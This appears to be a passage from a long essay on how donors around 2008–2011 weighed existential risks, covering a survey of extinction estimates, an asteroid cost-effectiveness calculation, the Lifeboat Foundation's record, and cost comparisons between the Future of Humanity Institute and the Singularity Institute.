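| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
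| All causes | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

The answers are consistent with several premises of the argument for putting AI first. Respondents thought a natural pandemic was more likely than any other named disaster except war to kill a million people, but one of the least likely to kill everyone. They also seem to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would be unusually likely to kill everyone. Their median estimates for AI were the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, whereas for engineered disease the median fell from 10 to 2 per cent. But AI only tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, and most of the total risk came from other causes. Taken at face value, the table gave donors no reason to rank AI above every other risk.

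Sandberg and Bostrom warned against taking the survey results at face value. They did not report how many people answered, and they left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero. People also tend to give a higher total for a danger when they see it broken into named parts, and to judge something more likely when it comes easily to mind. The respondents were at a four-day conference about catastrophes, which people who considered extinction far-fetched had less reason to attend. Yudkowsky, Phoenix and Treder were among the speakers.

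Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks, and cautioned that they were not necessarily representative of experts in general. For comparison he cited the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Its economists assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year when deciding how much weight to give the future, which comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century. The survey's median is only about twice as high, but neither figure was measured. The survey is good evidence that interested people in 2008 did not find a double-figure chance of extinction absurd, though it is very weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

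The participants were clearer about what to do for some dangers than for others. Several wanted fewer nuclear weapons, or at least too few to cause an existential catastrophe, and the group showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement, which some would have avoided funding, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have them first.

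### An asteroid calculation, and the number missing for AI

A worked example best shows the difference in evidence. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing even a very improbable extinction could be worth a great deal, because the loss would include all future human lives. He used asteroids as his example and estimated what a system to detect and deflect them would cost per year of life saved.

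He assumed that an asteroid had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction in the coming century, and that a $20 billion system would halve it. Without such a disaster, he supposed, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for another 1.6 million years. The calculation then goes as follows:

- **Life-years at stake:** 10 billion people × 1.6 million years = 1.6 × 10^16.
- **Reduction in the chance of extinction:** half of one in a million = 5 × 10^-7.
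- **Expected life-years saved:** 1.6 × 10^16 × 5 × 10^-7 = 8 billion.
- **Cost per life-year:** $20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50.

That is very cheap, mainly because the estimate assumes a long future. If humanity would last only another thousand years, the cost rises to $4,000 per life-year, which many health services would still pay. If one counts only 10 billion people with forty years of life left each, it is $100,000. Including the generations who would never be born, as Parfit's point suggests, therefore cuts the cost per life-year by a factor of tens of thousands.

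The inputs are rough, but researchers could improve them. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* kept Matheny's 50 per cent and took its cost estimate from a 2010 American report, which put a search for 90 per cent of the asteroids over 140 metres, plus one deflection test, at $250 million a year for a little under a decade. The total is less than $2.5 billion, though a single test is not a working defence. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth Objects*, used newer data on the risk and focused on the results of actual searches. Funders could also see the estimated risk fall. Open Philanthropy records that NASA's 2003 report projected an average of about 150 deaths a year from asteroids by 2008, that an official update in 2010 put the figure at 91, and that a 2012 presentation suggested 64. The estimates fell because astronomers had found more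 of the asteroids and could rule out a collision with them.

The same calculation for AI, using the survey's median of 5 per cent, gives an expected loss of 8 × 10^14 life-years, 50,000 times as much as for asteroids. To match Matheny's $2.50 per life-year, a million dollars would have to save 400,000 life-years, which means removing only one part in two billion of the risk. This helps explain why people who did such calculations gave to the Singularity Institute.

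The AI estimate lacks a figure for how much of the risk a given amount of money would remove. Matheny's 50 per cent was also an assumption, but it concerned a known procedure, in which astronomers find the object, calculate its orbit and push it. In 2008 nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, so nobody could say whether spending a million dollars on papers removed a thousandth of the danger or none of it. The papers might even have added to the danger by interesting the wrong people in the subject. The number of life-years at stake was huge, but calculating a cost per life-year also requires knowing whether the spending reduced the risk, and by how much.

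Yudkowsky accepted that AI catastrophes had no actuarial statistics like those for asteroid strikes, and thought this made them "more worrisome, not less". Without such statistics, nobody can dismiss these catastrophes by citing a tiny probability. But reasonable estimates also vary more widely in both directions, for the chance that a remedy would work as well as for the danger itself. A donor in 2008 who wanted a good chance of doing some measurable good had reason to pay for telescopes to look for asteroids, while one willing to accept a large chance of achieving nothing could reasonably choose AI.

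### Judging the choice from later evidence

Opinion about AI has since moved much closer to the Singularity Institute's, but people still disagree. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research scientists predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes most people in AI safety as uncertain, putting the risk at "5 or 15 or 30 percent". A reviewer for Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven, because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

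A donor who preferred to fund work on asteroids or engineered disease in 2008 was not necessarily reasoning badly, since the AI systems that later changed people's minds did not exist yet. Bostrom's rule for the first atomic bomb test, that the physicists had to decide with what they knew beforehand, also applies to anyone choosing between AI and the other risks at that time.

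## Covering every risk in one organisation: the Lifeboat Foundation

A comprehensive body is an organisation that commits to acting on every existential risk. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute studied large risks as a class but chose only a few to work on, so the institute was not comprehensive. The Lifeboat Foundation, a small American charity, came closest in the late 2000s. On its donor page, it calls its work "the most comprehensive effort being taken" to help humanity adopt powerful new technologies safely.

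In *Safeguarding Humanity*, posted on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog in early 2008, a contributor explained the appeal of covering every risk in one organisation. The contributor recalled being born into a world where government agencies, charities and universities might each have claimed part of the job of protecting humanity, but nobody claimed all of it. Even the United Nations Charter names only one existential risk, war. The contributor thought "safeguarding humanity" would once have been a plausible motto only for comic-book superheroes.

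### Klien and the space arks

Eric Klien set up the foundation in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to his biography on its website. Monoskop's short reference entry, *Lifeboat Foundation*, gives 2009, but that can't be right, because the donor list includes $6,000 from a supporter who joined in January 2003.

Klien had worked for a company that made software for analysing stocks, and did well enough on the stock market to retire in 1991. Two years later he launched the Atlantis Project, which planned an independent floating city in the Caribbean, free of what he saw as the failures of government. The city was never built. He then sold his interest in an online matchmaking service and ran a web-hosting company, which he sold in October 2005 to work on Lifeboat full-time. The foundation was therefore a part-time project for its first three years or so.

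It also began with a much narrower idea. Patrick Salsbury, in *lifeboat foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, an undated notice on the Foresight Institute's website, described Lifeboat as Klien's latest project. He liked its plan for "space arks" that would carry life away from Earth, but found its language alarmist. The foundation declared in its FAQ that grey goo was inevitable and would end life. Anyone who believed this would have little reason to work on defences, because leaving Earth would be the only sensible plan.

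By October 2006 the foundation had changed its emphasis. According to a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*, it wanted to speed up defences against viruses and nanotechnology, and saw space colonies as a fallback if those failed. It kept the older idea, though, and in 2007 absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, which hoped to keep a disaster-proof record of human civilisation on the Moon.

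### Shields and preservers

The foundation sorted its programmes into "shields", which would prevent existential disasters, and "preservers", which would help civilisation survive them. In an early brochure, the Lifeboat Foundation listed six current programmes and began a longer list of future ones:

| Programme | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AsteroidShield | Protect against asteroid strikes | Current |
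| BioShield | Protect against bioweapons and pandemics | Current |
| InternetShield | Protect hospitals, utilities and future factories from attacks over the internet | Current |
| NanoShield | Protect against self-copying machines and other nanoweapons | Current |
| SecurityPreserver | Find terrorists before they attack | Current |
| Space Habitats | Spread human civilisation beyond Earth | Current |
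| BioPreserver | Preserve animal life and diversity | Future |
| ClimateShield | Protect against global warming | Future |
| CommPreserver | Keep communications going after a disaster | Future |

The Lifeboat Foundation also lists programmes on nuclear war, particle accelerators, energy supply, the preservation of knowledge, the abuse of brain-altering drugs and devices, and life extension.

The foundation applied its own labels loosely. SecurityPreserver would have relied on surveillance and "sousveillance", in which ordinary people do the watching, to prevent attacks, so by the foundation's definition it should have been a shield. Extending people's lives may be good, but it doesn't protect against any catastrophe.

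More oddly, none of the six current programmes dealt with war between nuclear powers or with AI, which Bostrom had ranked second and fourth among sudden extinctions in 2002. The mission statement named AI, but in 2006 protection against it was still a programme for the future. The foundation later collected donations for an AIShield, and Monoskop's entry, which lists board members as of 2016, describes the foundation as working on a prototype Friendly AI. At that time, MIRI's researchers, who worked only on AI, were still trying to establish the mathematical foundations for such a system.

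The foundation also occasionally argued for withholding knowledge, which it could do without a laboratory. For example, it opposed the American government's decision to post the recipe for the 1918 influenza virus on the internet.

### A very large advisory board

In October 2006 the scientific advisory board had 221 members, including three Nobel laureates. Klien's biography now gives a total of more than 3,000 members across several boards, including five laureates, two of whom are on a memorial board. The growth was deliberate; according to the biography, Klien believes in "assembling the largest collection of the best people he can find".

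It is harder to find out what the members did. The foundation had some committed people: in 2006 Michael Anissimov was its fundraising director, and Michael Vassar, later president of the Singularity Institute, was its director of long-term strategy. But most board members had other jobs and no particular obligation to the foundation.

In early 2008, a new member wrote on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog about a practical use for its boards. While telling an acquaintance about Lifeboat, the member showed her the biography of Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. She objected to his long beard, which she took as a sign of a large ego. The member eventually won her over, or at least got her to listen, by listing the most prominent board members and their degrees. The member admitted that this was an appeal to authority, which proves nothing about an idea, and regretted it at first, but decided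 that it was useful for getting someone to listen.

That is probably a fair account of what a large board can do for a small charity, but a board cannot replace a staff. If each of 3,000 advisers gave one hour a year, the foundation would have 3,000 hours, about what one and a half full-time employees work in a year, and somebody would have to organise their work.

### The Lifeboat 500 and the bitcoins

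The foundation's best-known fundraising scheme was the Lifeboat 500, which people could join "for the price of a cup of coffee a day". A list of the Lifeboat Foundation's donors that runs to the end of 2024 shows ten active members, seven of whom joined between 2006 and 2008. Six of the ten had each paid or pledged a total of exactly $25,000, which would take twenty-five years to pay at $2.74 a day. Together the ten had paid about $98,000 and pledged about $195,000 more. The scheme fell far short of 500 members, although some former members may have dropped off the active list.

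Several donors were well known in the field. Ray Kurzweil gave about $10,400 and Jaan Tallinn $10,600. Jason Matheny, who had calculated the cost of protecting humanity from asteroids, gave $5,005. One supporter gave a volunteer free room and board for eleven months.

The donor list gives a running total for each person, so it does not show annual income. By the end of 2011 the foundation had raised a little over $500,000 in total. A contributor to the foundation's blog reported that the Singularity Institute had raised more than that in 2007 alone.

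Later the foundation received a large amount of bitcoin and announced what it called the world's first bitcoin endowment fund. In 2021 the cryptocurrency news site Protos reported, in *What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?*, that the foundation's website listed 546.9 bitcoins in the fund, but the 13 addresses it gave held only 31.21 of the 1,172.74 they had received. The withdrawals had been worth about $2.89 million at the time, and most went to exchanges or to "mixers", services that obscure where coins have come from. The only stated uses Protos found were buying equipment to mine more cryptocurrency and trading to diversify the fund.

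These figures are uncertain because, as Protos conceded, most of the money might still be held on exchanges. The total received would also count some coins twice if the foundation had moved them between its own addresses. The article includes no reply from the foundation. But if even half of the $2.89 million was available for programmes, that was more than twice everything the foundation had raised by 2011, and the programmes did not visibly grow.

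Protos also reported that the IRS automatically revoked the foundation's charitable tax exemption in 2020 because it had filed no returns for three years in a row. The foundation apparently regained the exemption, as Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, a directory entry, lists it as tax-exempt with a ruling date of August 2024.

### What it announced and what it did

In late 2007 and early 2008, contributors to the foundation's blog mostly passed on news of other people's research, such as a sensor for avian influenza, a gene therapy that protected mice from radiation, and a study of using mirrors to push asteroids off course. In November 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation asked for money on Facebook to fund NanoShield, which it described as a long-term research project to create an immune system against dangerous nanotechnology. It also began planning its first conference, a free event in the virtual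 world Second Life. It gave a Guardian Award every year, which Bill Joy and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas shared in 2006.

By the end of 2011, the foundation had spent most of its money on supporting conferences and publishing papers. In 2010, Sonia Arrison, a writer who sat on its advisory board and gave it $500, described it as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

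The foundation's activities are still of this kind. Near the end of 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $25,000, the same as one full Lifeboat 500 pledge. Among its achievements it listed:

- a new edition of *Visions of the Future*, a collection of science fiction and essays whose last edition had 730 pages;
- a redesigned website, and a blog with nearly 150,000 posts;
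- money for three classroom experiments that flew on a high-altitude glider;
- seed money for a children's bedtime book set on a Moon base;
- support for "countless conferences".

For most of the conferences, the foundation reports only that members of its boards spoke or took part. They include a workshop on blood tumours in London, the annual meeting of the Portuguese Society of Immunology and a conference on fuzzy systems, a branch of computing. The speakers would presumably have gone without the foundation, and blood tumours are not an existential risk. In January 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation was advertising for someone to supervise its headquarters, after training with its president near Austin, Texas. Protos had noticed an advertisement for the same post in 2021.

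In 2011 members of an internet forum argued about an article that called the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual". Its writer saw only a discussion list where a few people occasionally argued and a set of inactive boards, and thought the foundation existed mainly to raise money and give its founder a high profile. Most of the article attacked Klien himself, which some forum members objected to. One thought it relied on a politically partisan source, and another complained that the person who posted the link was treating Klien and the foundation as the same thing. A third pointed out that the article also criticised the foundation separately. Another member was unimpressed by the personal attack but still worried about the foundation's effectiveness, and asked what it had achieved, but nobody gave an example.

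The critic could judge only from outside, and "nothing" was too strong, since the foundation had paid for conferences and papers. But the objections were about whether the critic had been fair to Klien, and they didn't address the complaint about results. A reader of the career network's list of promising charities had made the same complaint, and the foundation's own reports of its activities contain little evidence against it.

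### What a comprehensive body could add

Lifeboat's poor record doesn't prove that covering every risk is a mistake, since a badly run group that focused on one risk would also have achieved little. There are three decent arguments for covering them all in one organisation.

Unless somebody compares the risks, donors will tend to fund work on whichever danger they heard about first. A group that covers every risk is well placed to make the comparison, but it has a conflict of interest, because an organisation with a programme for every danger will be reluctant to announce that one of its programmes is pointless. A group also doesn't need a plan to defeat each danger in order to compare them, as long as it knows about them all.

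A broad organisation should also help with neglected risks, which may need somebody to take responsibility for them. By 2008 most of the familiar dangers had at least one group working on them. The B612 Foundation worked on asteroids, Phoenix and Treder on molecular manufacturing, and the Singularity Institute on AI. A comprehensive body could take responsibility for stranger risks, such as accidents in particle accelerators, and notice new ones, but it would have to do more than list them. In January 2008 a contributor to the Lifeboat Foundation's blog reported that scientists had synthesised the 582,970 "letters" of a bacterium's genetic code, about twenty times the length of anything they had made before. The contributor rightly called this particularly relevant to BioShield, but did not say how BioShield would respond.

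The best of the three arguments concerns cross-risk measures, precautions such as food stores that help against many catastrophes at once. A group that works only on asteroids has little reason to pay for them, so if everyone specialises, such measures may get less money than they deserve. Seth Baum gave GiveWell a list of them in 2013:

- grain stores and bunkers;
- colonies in space;
- more open politics, and more goodwill between countries;
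- energy conservation, which would limit climate change and also competition between countries;
- towns and regions that can supply more of their own needs.

GiveWell's researchers added keeping people and knowledge safe so that survivors could rebuild.

Baum's advice was awkward for Lifeboat, whose most prominent cross-risk measure was Space Habitats. He reported a general consensus that grain stores or bunkers on Earth would probably protect people more cheaply than space colonies for decades at least, and possibly for hundreds of millions of years. He also thought governments would more readily pay for preparations that helped with common disasters such as hurricanes and droughts. If so, grain stores may belong with an ordinary emergency agency, with a few researchers urging it to plan for worse disasters. Cross-risk measures do need someone to promote them, but that person could work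 at a general-risk group.

However, expertise in one risk does not easily transfer to another. Deflecting an asteroid requires people who can calculate orbits, and stopping an epidemic requires people who understand viruses. Neither group is likely to know much about how an AI chooses its goals. Lifeboat's boards included many such specialists, but an adviser who answers occasional emails is not doing research, and a small staff could hardly judge work in all these fields.

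A long list of programmes can also hide how little is going on. When Ed Lu and his colleagues at B612 proposed their gravity tractor, other engineers could check whether it would work. B612 had only one subject, so every donor would have known if it had produced nothing in ten years. A donor who looks at fifteen shields and preservers may assume that some of them are making progress. The journalist Ashlee Vance, who wrote about the Lifeboat Foundation in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in December 2011, found it unclear how far along any of its projects were.

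### "Risks Not Worth Worrying About"

The objection that money and time are limited came from inside the foundation. On 21 August 2007 Tom McCabe published *Risks Not Worth Worrying About* on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. He wrote that the foundation and others would ideally identify and act against every existential risk, but that this "simply isn't realistic". Their budget and working hours were limited, and neither was large even by the standards of charities, so he argued that they should do the most good they could, even if that meant ignoring some dangers completely. He considered people's preference for eliminating a risk entirely to be a bias rather than a good strategy.

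McCabe offered three rules of thumb:

- **Famous risks** are hard to influence. Once a danger has become an issue in everyday politics, a small group could spend millions of dollars for little gain.
- **Natural risks** must be very improbable, because people have lived with them for a hundred thousand years.
- **Risks that nobody can affect** are safe to ignore. Knowing that there is a 1 per cent chance of doom next Thursday is useless to someone who can't change it.

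For natural risks he recommended Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has not yet happened. After *n* periods without the event, the estimated chance of it happening in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). A hundred thousand years without extinction is 1,000 centuries, so the chance of a natural extinction in the next century would be 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent.

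He then went through the dangers one by one:

| Danger | McCabe's advice | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerator accidents | Ignore | Cosmic rays with a million times the energy have struck Earth for four billion years |
| Somebody switching off our simulated universe | Ignore | Nobody knows which actions would make this less likely, and trying might make it worse |
| Solar flares, exploding stars, supervolcanoes, loss of biodiversity, air pollution and similar dangers | Ignore | Not serious, and mostly impossible to prevent |
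| Asteroids | Lower priority | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million over the next century or so, and expensive to prevent |
| Climate change | Lower priority | Fairly probable, but not severe enough, and politically stuck |
| Nuclear war | Prepare, but don't try to prevent | Small groups cannot stop it, but published guides explain how to survive it |
| Terrorism | No separate plan | Terrorists want someone left alive, and a virus or hostile AI is as deadly whoever releases it |

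He wanted every transhumanist organisation to have a contingency plan for nuclear war, so that the people trying to save the planet would not be "collateral damage" in somebody else's war. He did not rank the remaining risks, but he had removed or demoted most of the familiar ones, and his examples in the paragraph on terrorism were a virus, a self-copying nanomachine and an unfriendly AI.

Some of this was careless. His list of natural scenarios includes air pollution and the loss of biodiversity, although people cause them. He also argued that an accelerator disaster would already have happened if it were possible, overlooking the survivorship bias that Tegmark and Bostrom had described two years earlier.

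McCabe's readers made several good objections. One doubted that past warming of 6 to 9 degrees without a mass extinction proved much. The reader argued that earlier warming may have had a different cause and corrected itself, whereas today's might reinforce itself, and that even modest changes could destabilise parts of the world. The same reader compared terrorists to missiles that nobody can recall after launch, but whose warheads grow more powerful as technology improves. Someone who becomes a terrorist in an age of suicide bombs might have the means to kill everyone twenty years later.

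Another reader, concerned about diminishing returns, asked how many people were already working on each problem, and said that Lifeboat, which presumably kept track of this, should publish rough estimates of what others were spending. The reader compared the choice to starting a business. If five companies already sell apple-flavoured toothpaste, a sixth is probably a bad idea, and if nobody sells it, a founder should first find out whether there is a good reason. Such estimates would have helped donors, and a group covering every risk could have provided them without running any programmes.

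The longest exchange was with a reader who wanted the foundation to take public positions. The reader argued that this would cost little and that estimates of risk can be badly wrong, as NASA's were before it lost two space shuttles. The reader suggested that Lifeboat support a climate bill then before Congress, which might cut coal's share of electricity from a projected 58 per cent to as little as 11. It could also support a fuller survey of asteroids, which would replace a statistical guess with knowledge of the actual objects.

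McCabe replied bluntly that people in government did not listen to transhumanists, and that Al Gore, with an Oscar and millions of dollars, could not get such bills passed either. He said the record of past impacts already showed the level of danger from asteroids, and he put the chance that a ten-kilometre object would hit Earth in ten years' time at around one in fifty million.

He was probably right about the foundation's influence on Congress. His reader had the better argument on asteroids, because a survey can find a particular object on course to hit Earth, or establish that there isn't one, which statistics can't do. But NASA had the telescopes, so this was a poor reason for Lifeboat to run an AsteroidShield, though a good one to support the search.

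A final reader questioned the rule about natural risks. If 100 civilisations double in size every generation, and each has a 10 per cent chance of destruction in each generation, their expected total population still grows by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 × 2) per generation. Most people who ever live will therefore live late, in civilisations that have been lucky so far. These people will tend to underestimate the danger, and we may be among them.

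### Studying every risk and acting on every risk

McCabe's argument is sound, but it applies only to action. A small group that spends a year on an asteroid defence cannot also spend it on AI, and one that divides the year among fifteen defences will finish none of them. Even the Nuclear Threat Initiative, with $17–18 million a year, mostly confined itself to nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. In 2008 nobody who talked openly about existential risk had nearly enough money to run a body that was comprehensive in more than name.

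Studying every risk is different from acting on every risk, because it costs far less. McCabe had to do some of this study himself before he could decide which risks to drop. He needed a probability for asteroids, the energy of cosmic rays and the conclusions of the latest international climate report. His post is in effect a quick study of every risk, and in it he advises acting on only a few. One researcher could do Matheny's calculation, but the defence it described would cost $20 billion.

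A group with two or three researchers cannot study a dozen subjects in depth, so it has reason to survey every danger briefly and then examine a few properly. The survey also has to be repeated, as the replies about terrorism and the space shuttle suggest. McCabe's grounds for ignoring a danger were that it was improbable, that nobody could affect it, or that politicians had already made it intractable. Any of these can change, and a group that has stopped looking will not notice when one does.

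McCabe did object to one inexpensive activity, taking public positions on risks outside the group's priorities. But he was arguing against lobbying by people whom politicians ignored, so a foundation could follow his advice fully and still carefully monitor every danger on its list.

His post therefore doesn't undermine the case for studying a wide range of risks, which a general-risk group can do. Bostrom's institute did roughly this when it produced a book on thirteen dangers and later put most of its effort into one. The case for acting on a wide range of risks depends mainly on measures that work across risks, and there is little evidence about these. In February 2014 GiveWell's researchers wrote that they had no strong view on whether work on particular risks or work across risks was likely to do more good. They had a somewhat better idea of what a donor could achieve on individual risks.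 For the general category, they did not know which measures were most effective, how extra money would reduce the danger or what the existing groups had achieved. They listed the choice between the two approaches among the questions for further research.

This was an admission of ignorance, not a finding that the two approaches are equally good. It still gives donors a slight reason to fund work on specific risks, because a mistake is easier to correct when they can tell whether their money is having an effect.

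The later work of GiveWell's staff and their successors at Open Philanthropy offers another useful, though not controlled, comparison. They briefly studied nearly every risk, including climate change, asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biological threats, molecular manufacturing and AI. By 2025 Open Philanthropy, which had vastly more money than Lifeboat, had chosen only four focus areas in global catastrophic risk: AI, pandemics, forecasting, and building up the field as a whole. The last two apply across risks rather than to a single one.

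## What donors could learn from output and budgets

A group is worth a donor's support if an extra donation to it would add more than the same money would add elsewhere. How much the group has achieved per dollar so far doesn't necessarily show this. A group with an excellent record may already have all the money it can use. Extra money may be more useful to a group with a poor record if it has just met a good researcher it can't afford to hire. Charity evaluators use the term "room for more funding" for the amount of useful work a group could add with more money.

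Between 2010 and 2012, several outsiders tried to judge whether the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute were good places to donate. Much of the discussion was about averages, because past output was the easiest thing to count.

### Why there was no outcome to measure

A charity that gives out mosquito nets can compare malaria cases in villages with and without them, but a group that wants to prevent human extinction has only one world to observe. Suppose the chance of extinction this century would be 20 per cent without the group's work, and the work may have cut it to 19. Humanity then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving if the work succeeded, and an 80 per cent chance if it did nothing. Humanity's survival to 2100 would therefore raise the odds that the work succeeded by a factor of only 81/80, or 1.0125, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to evaluate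 the work.

For AI risk there was also no intermediate measure like the number of asteroids found, so evaluators looked at papers, citations, attendance, endorsements, financial accounts and the staff's general competence. These can suggest whether a group can do difficult work, but not whether that work makes extinction less likely.

### Sotala's comparison

Kaj Sotala, a Less Wrong contributor, wanted to know which of the two institutes would make better use of his donations, so he published a comparison, *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, in September 2011. He took the Oxford institute's record from its own achievement report. The Singularity Institute had no equivalent, so he relied mostly on its blog. He counted only concrete outputs, not successful fundraising or hiring.

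| | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations | 59, all to the journal articles | 1 |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Policy advice | 23 groups or events | None listed |
| Events | 3 | Three annual Singularity Summits, a Summit in Australia and several others |
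| Visitors | "A number of" distinguished academics | 27 visiting fellows |
| Online | None listed | Less Wrong; The Uncertain Future |
| Known income | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008); $628,000 (2009) |

The citation counts came from Google Scholar, which includes self-citations and some pages that shouldn't count. Sotala doubted that the counts meant very much, since papers from 2010 had barely had time to be cited. One of his readers also objected to the row for visiting fellows, because fellows are an input and their number would be the same if they had all done nothing during their stay.

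The two groups had similar numbers of paid staff. The Singularity Institute paid three salaries in both 2008 and 2009. At Oxford, Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff for half of the two years covered by the achievement report.

Sotala found it hard to say which group deserved his money. Oxford's accomplishments seemed much more impressive overall, which suggested it might be the better choice, but it was less focused on AI. The Singularity Institute was also changing quickly. It had stopped pursuing general AI, Goertzel had left, and Yudkowsky was no longer writing the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality that Sotala thought was possibly the institute's biggest achievement of the period. These changes are a good reason not to treat the average as a forecast.

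The comparison also probably covers different periods for the two institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute's website about its work on catastrophic risk mentioned the July 2008 conference and the essay collection published that month, but neither is among the events and books that Sotala took from the achievement report. The report probably starts that autumn, which would put the institute's largest project on catastrophic risk just outside it. The Singularity Institute's papers came from all three calendar years.

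### Cost per paper and per citation

Sotala did not calculate a cost per paper, partly because he did not know what Oxford had spent. One of his readers supplied the estimate of $711,000. According to Oxford's annual report for 2008–09, donations of about £231,000, including £161,308 from one anonymous philanthropist, made up approximately half the budget. The reader doubled the total donations to £462,000 and converted the result to dollars.

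A rough calculation needs several more assumptions:

- Oxford's achievement report covers two years, and the institute spent $711,000 in each. That makes $1.42 million.
- The Singularity Institute spent what it received, and received as much in 2010 as in 2009. That makes $1.68 million over three years.
- Each group spent all its money on producing papers.

The last assumption is plainly false for both, but without it someone would have to decide how much time Sandberg spent on radio interviews, or how much Yudkowsky spent on essays.

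| | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per paper, leaving out book chapters | $65,000 | $112,000 |
| Cost per paper, including book chapters | $25,000 | $112,000 |
| Cost per citation | $24,000 | $1.68 million |
| Cost per citation without Oxford's most cited article | $71,000 | $1.68 million |

Oxford does better on every measure. The size of its lead in citations depends heavily on one article about cognitive enhancement, which had 39 of its 59 citations. Bostrom had posted a draft on his website in 2006, so the article had much longer to be cited than the rest. Sotala also wanted to include Oxford's 2008 roadmap for copying a human brain into a computer, which had 15 citations. Counting the roadmap but not the enhancement article gives 35 citations, at about $41,000 each. The Singularity Institute's cost per citation means little, because it had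 only one citation and a second would have halved the figure.

Oxford's spending is also uncertain. A reader found that it had budgeted £263,113 for 2006–07 but spent £135,815. If it underspent to the same degree later, all its costs in the table fall by nearly half. But the same reader suspected a misreading of the budget tables, and others thought the institute would have hired more people if it had had the money. Much of the budget may also have gone on non-salary costs such as conferences, travel, pensions and the university's charges for office space.

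Some of the work attributed to Oxford may have cost its donors nothing. The institute did not pay research associates such as Robin Hanson, who drew their salaries elsewhere. They and other academics might have written some of the same papers without the institute, in which case those papers did not result from its donors' money.

Even with accurate figures for average output per dollar, a donor would not know how much an extra donation would achieve. One reader imagined two groups that each spend $500,000 and achieve the same amount, although one has to spend $250,000 of it on fundraising. Their averages are equal, but that group achieved its results with the remaining $250,000, so an extra donation should achieve twice as much there if it requires no extra fundraising.

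### Counting only existential risk, or counting Less Wrong

A donor who cared only about existential risk had little reason to value a paper on cognitive enhancement, but Sotala did not sort Oxford's 22 journal articles by subject. If all 15 of the Singularity Institute's papers were relevant to existential risk, Oxford was cheaper per relevant paper only if at least 13 of its articles were too. With 12, Oxford's cost would be $118,500 per relevant article, higher than the Singularity Institute's.

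Among the 22, "Probing the Improbable" clearly qualifies, since it is about how to judge risks with low probabilities and high stakes. The institute's other work on the subject includes a book chapter, "The Future of Humanity" (2009), and a journal article, "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), both listed in the University of Oxford's case study of Bostrom's research on humanity's future. A forum post, *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*, adds a technical report, Stuart Armstrong's "Utility Indifference" (2010). If these four works were all that the institute produced on the subject in two years, each would have cost about $356,000, more than three times as much as a Singularity Institute paper. The institute surely produced more than these four, but it is much less clear whether its work on the subject included 13 journal articles.

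The ranking by citations is more robust. "Probing the Improbable" alone had five citations, which works out at $284,000 per citation, still about a sixth of the Singularity Institute's figure.

A donor making an unrestricted gift can reasonably count Oxford's whole budget as the cost of its relevant papers, because the institute could spend the gift on any of its subjects. The average for the whole institute matters much less if the donor can pay for a particular post on AI.

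Counting Less Wrong shifts the comparison the other way. The site had more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010, so even if the Singularity Institute had spent all its money on it, each visitor would have cost less than $1.70. Sotala thought the Sequences, at about a million words, might have a bigger impact than all the articles from both institutes together, though he admitted this was very hard to quantify. Nobody knew how many visitors had read only one page or how many had changed career.

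Credit for Less Wrong is also disputed. Both institutes claimed it as an achievement, but Sotala credited it to the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had done so much of the work. A reader described Oxford's contribution as mainly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias.

Some readers thought papers had an advantage over the essays because other researchers could cite them and be taken seriously. One replied that people may favour citations because they are easier to count than converts. Both points seem right, but for a donor in 2011 it mattered more that the Sequences were already written. They had improved the Singularity Institute's record enormously, but a new donation would not fund them.

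### The Singularity Institute's tax returns

In 2011 a Less Wrong reader with no connection to the Singularity Institute went through its American tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI—An Examination*. The reader had never donated to the institute but had pledged to pay for someone to attend its rationality camp.

The reader had expected an organisation that lost money, a Summit that lost money, many small donors and a salary of about $70,000 for Yudkowsky. All four guesses were wrong:

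- The institute took in more than it spent in every year except 2008.
- The Summit, which had been free until 2008, produced a surplus in 2010.
- Three people gave $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from Peter Thiel.
- The filing for 2009 put Yudkowsky's pay at $95,000, though he explained that a payroll company had wrongly included his first month's salary for 2010.

The institute's savings could not cover a year's costs, so losing one or two large donors could have forced it to shrink. The reader also found a $70,179 discrepancy in the opening balance for 2006, but later filings had the expected totals, so the money was not missing.

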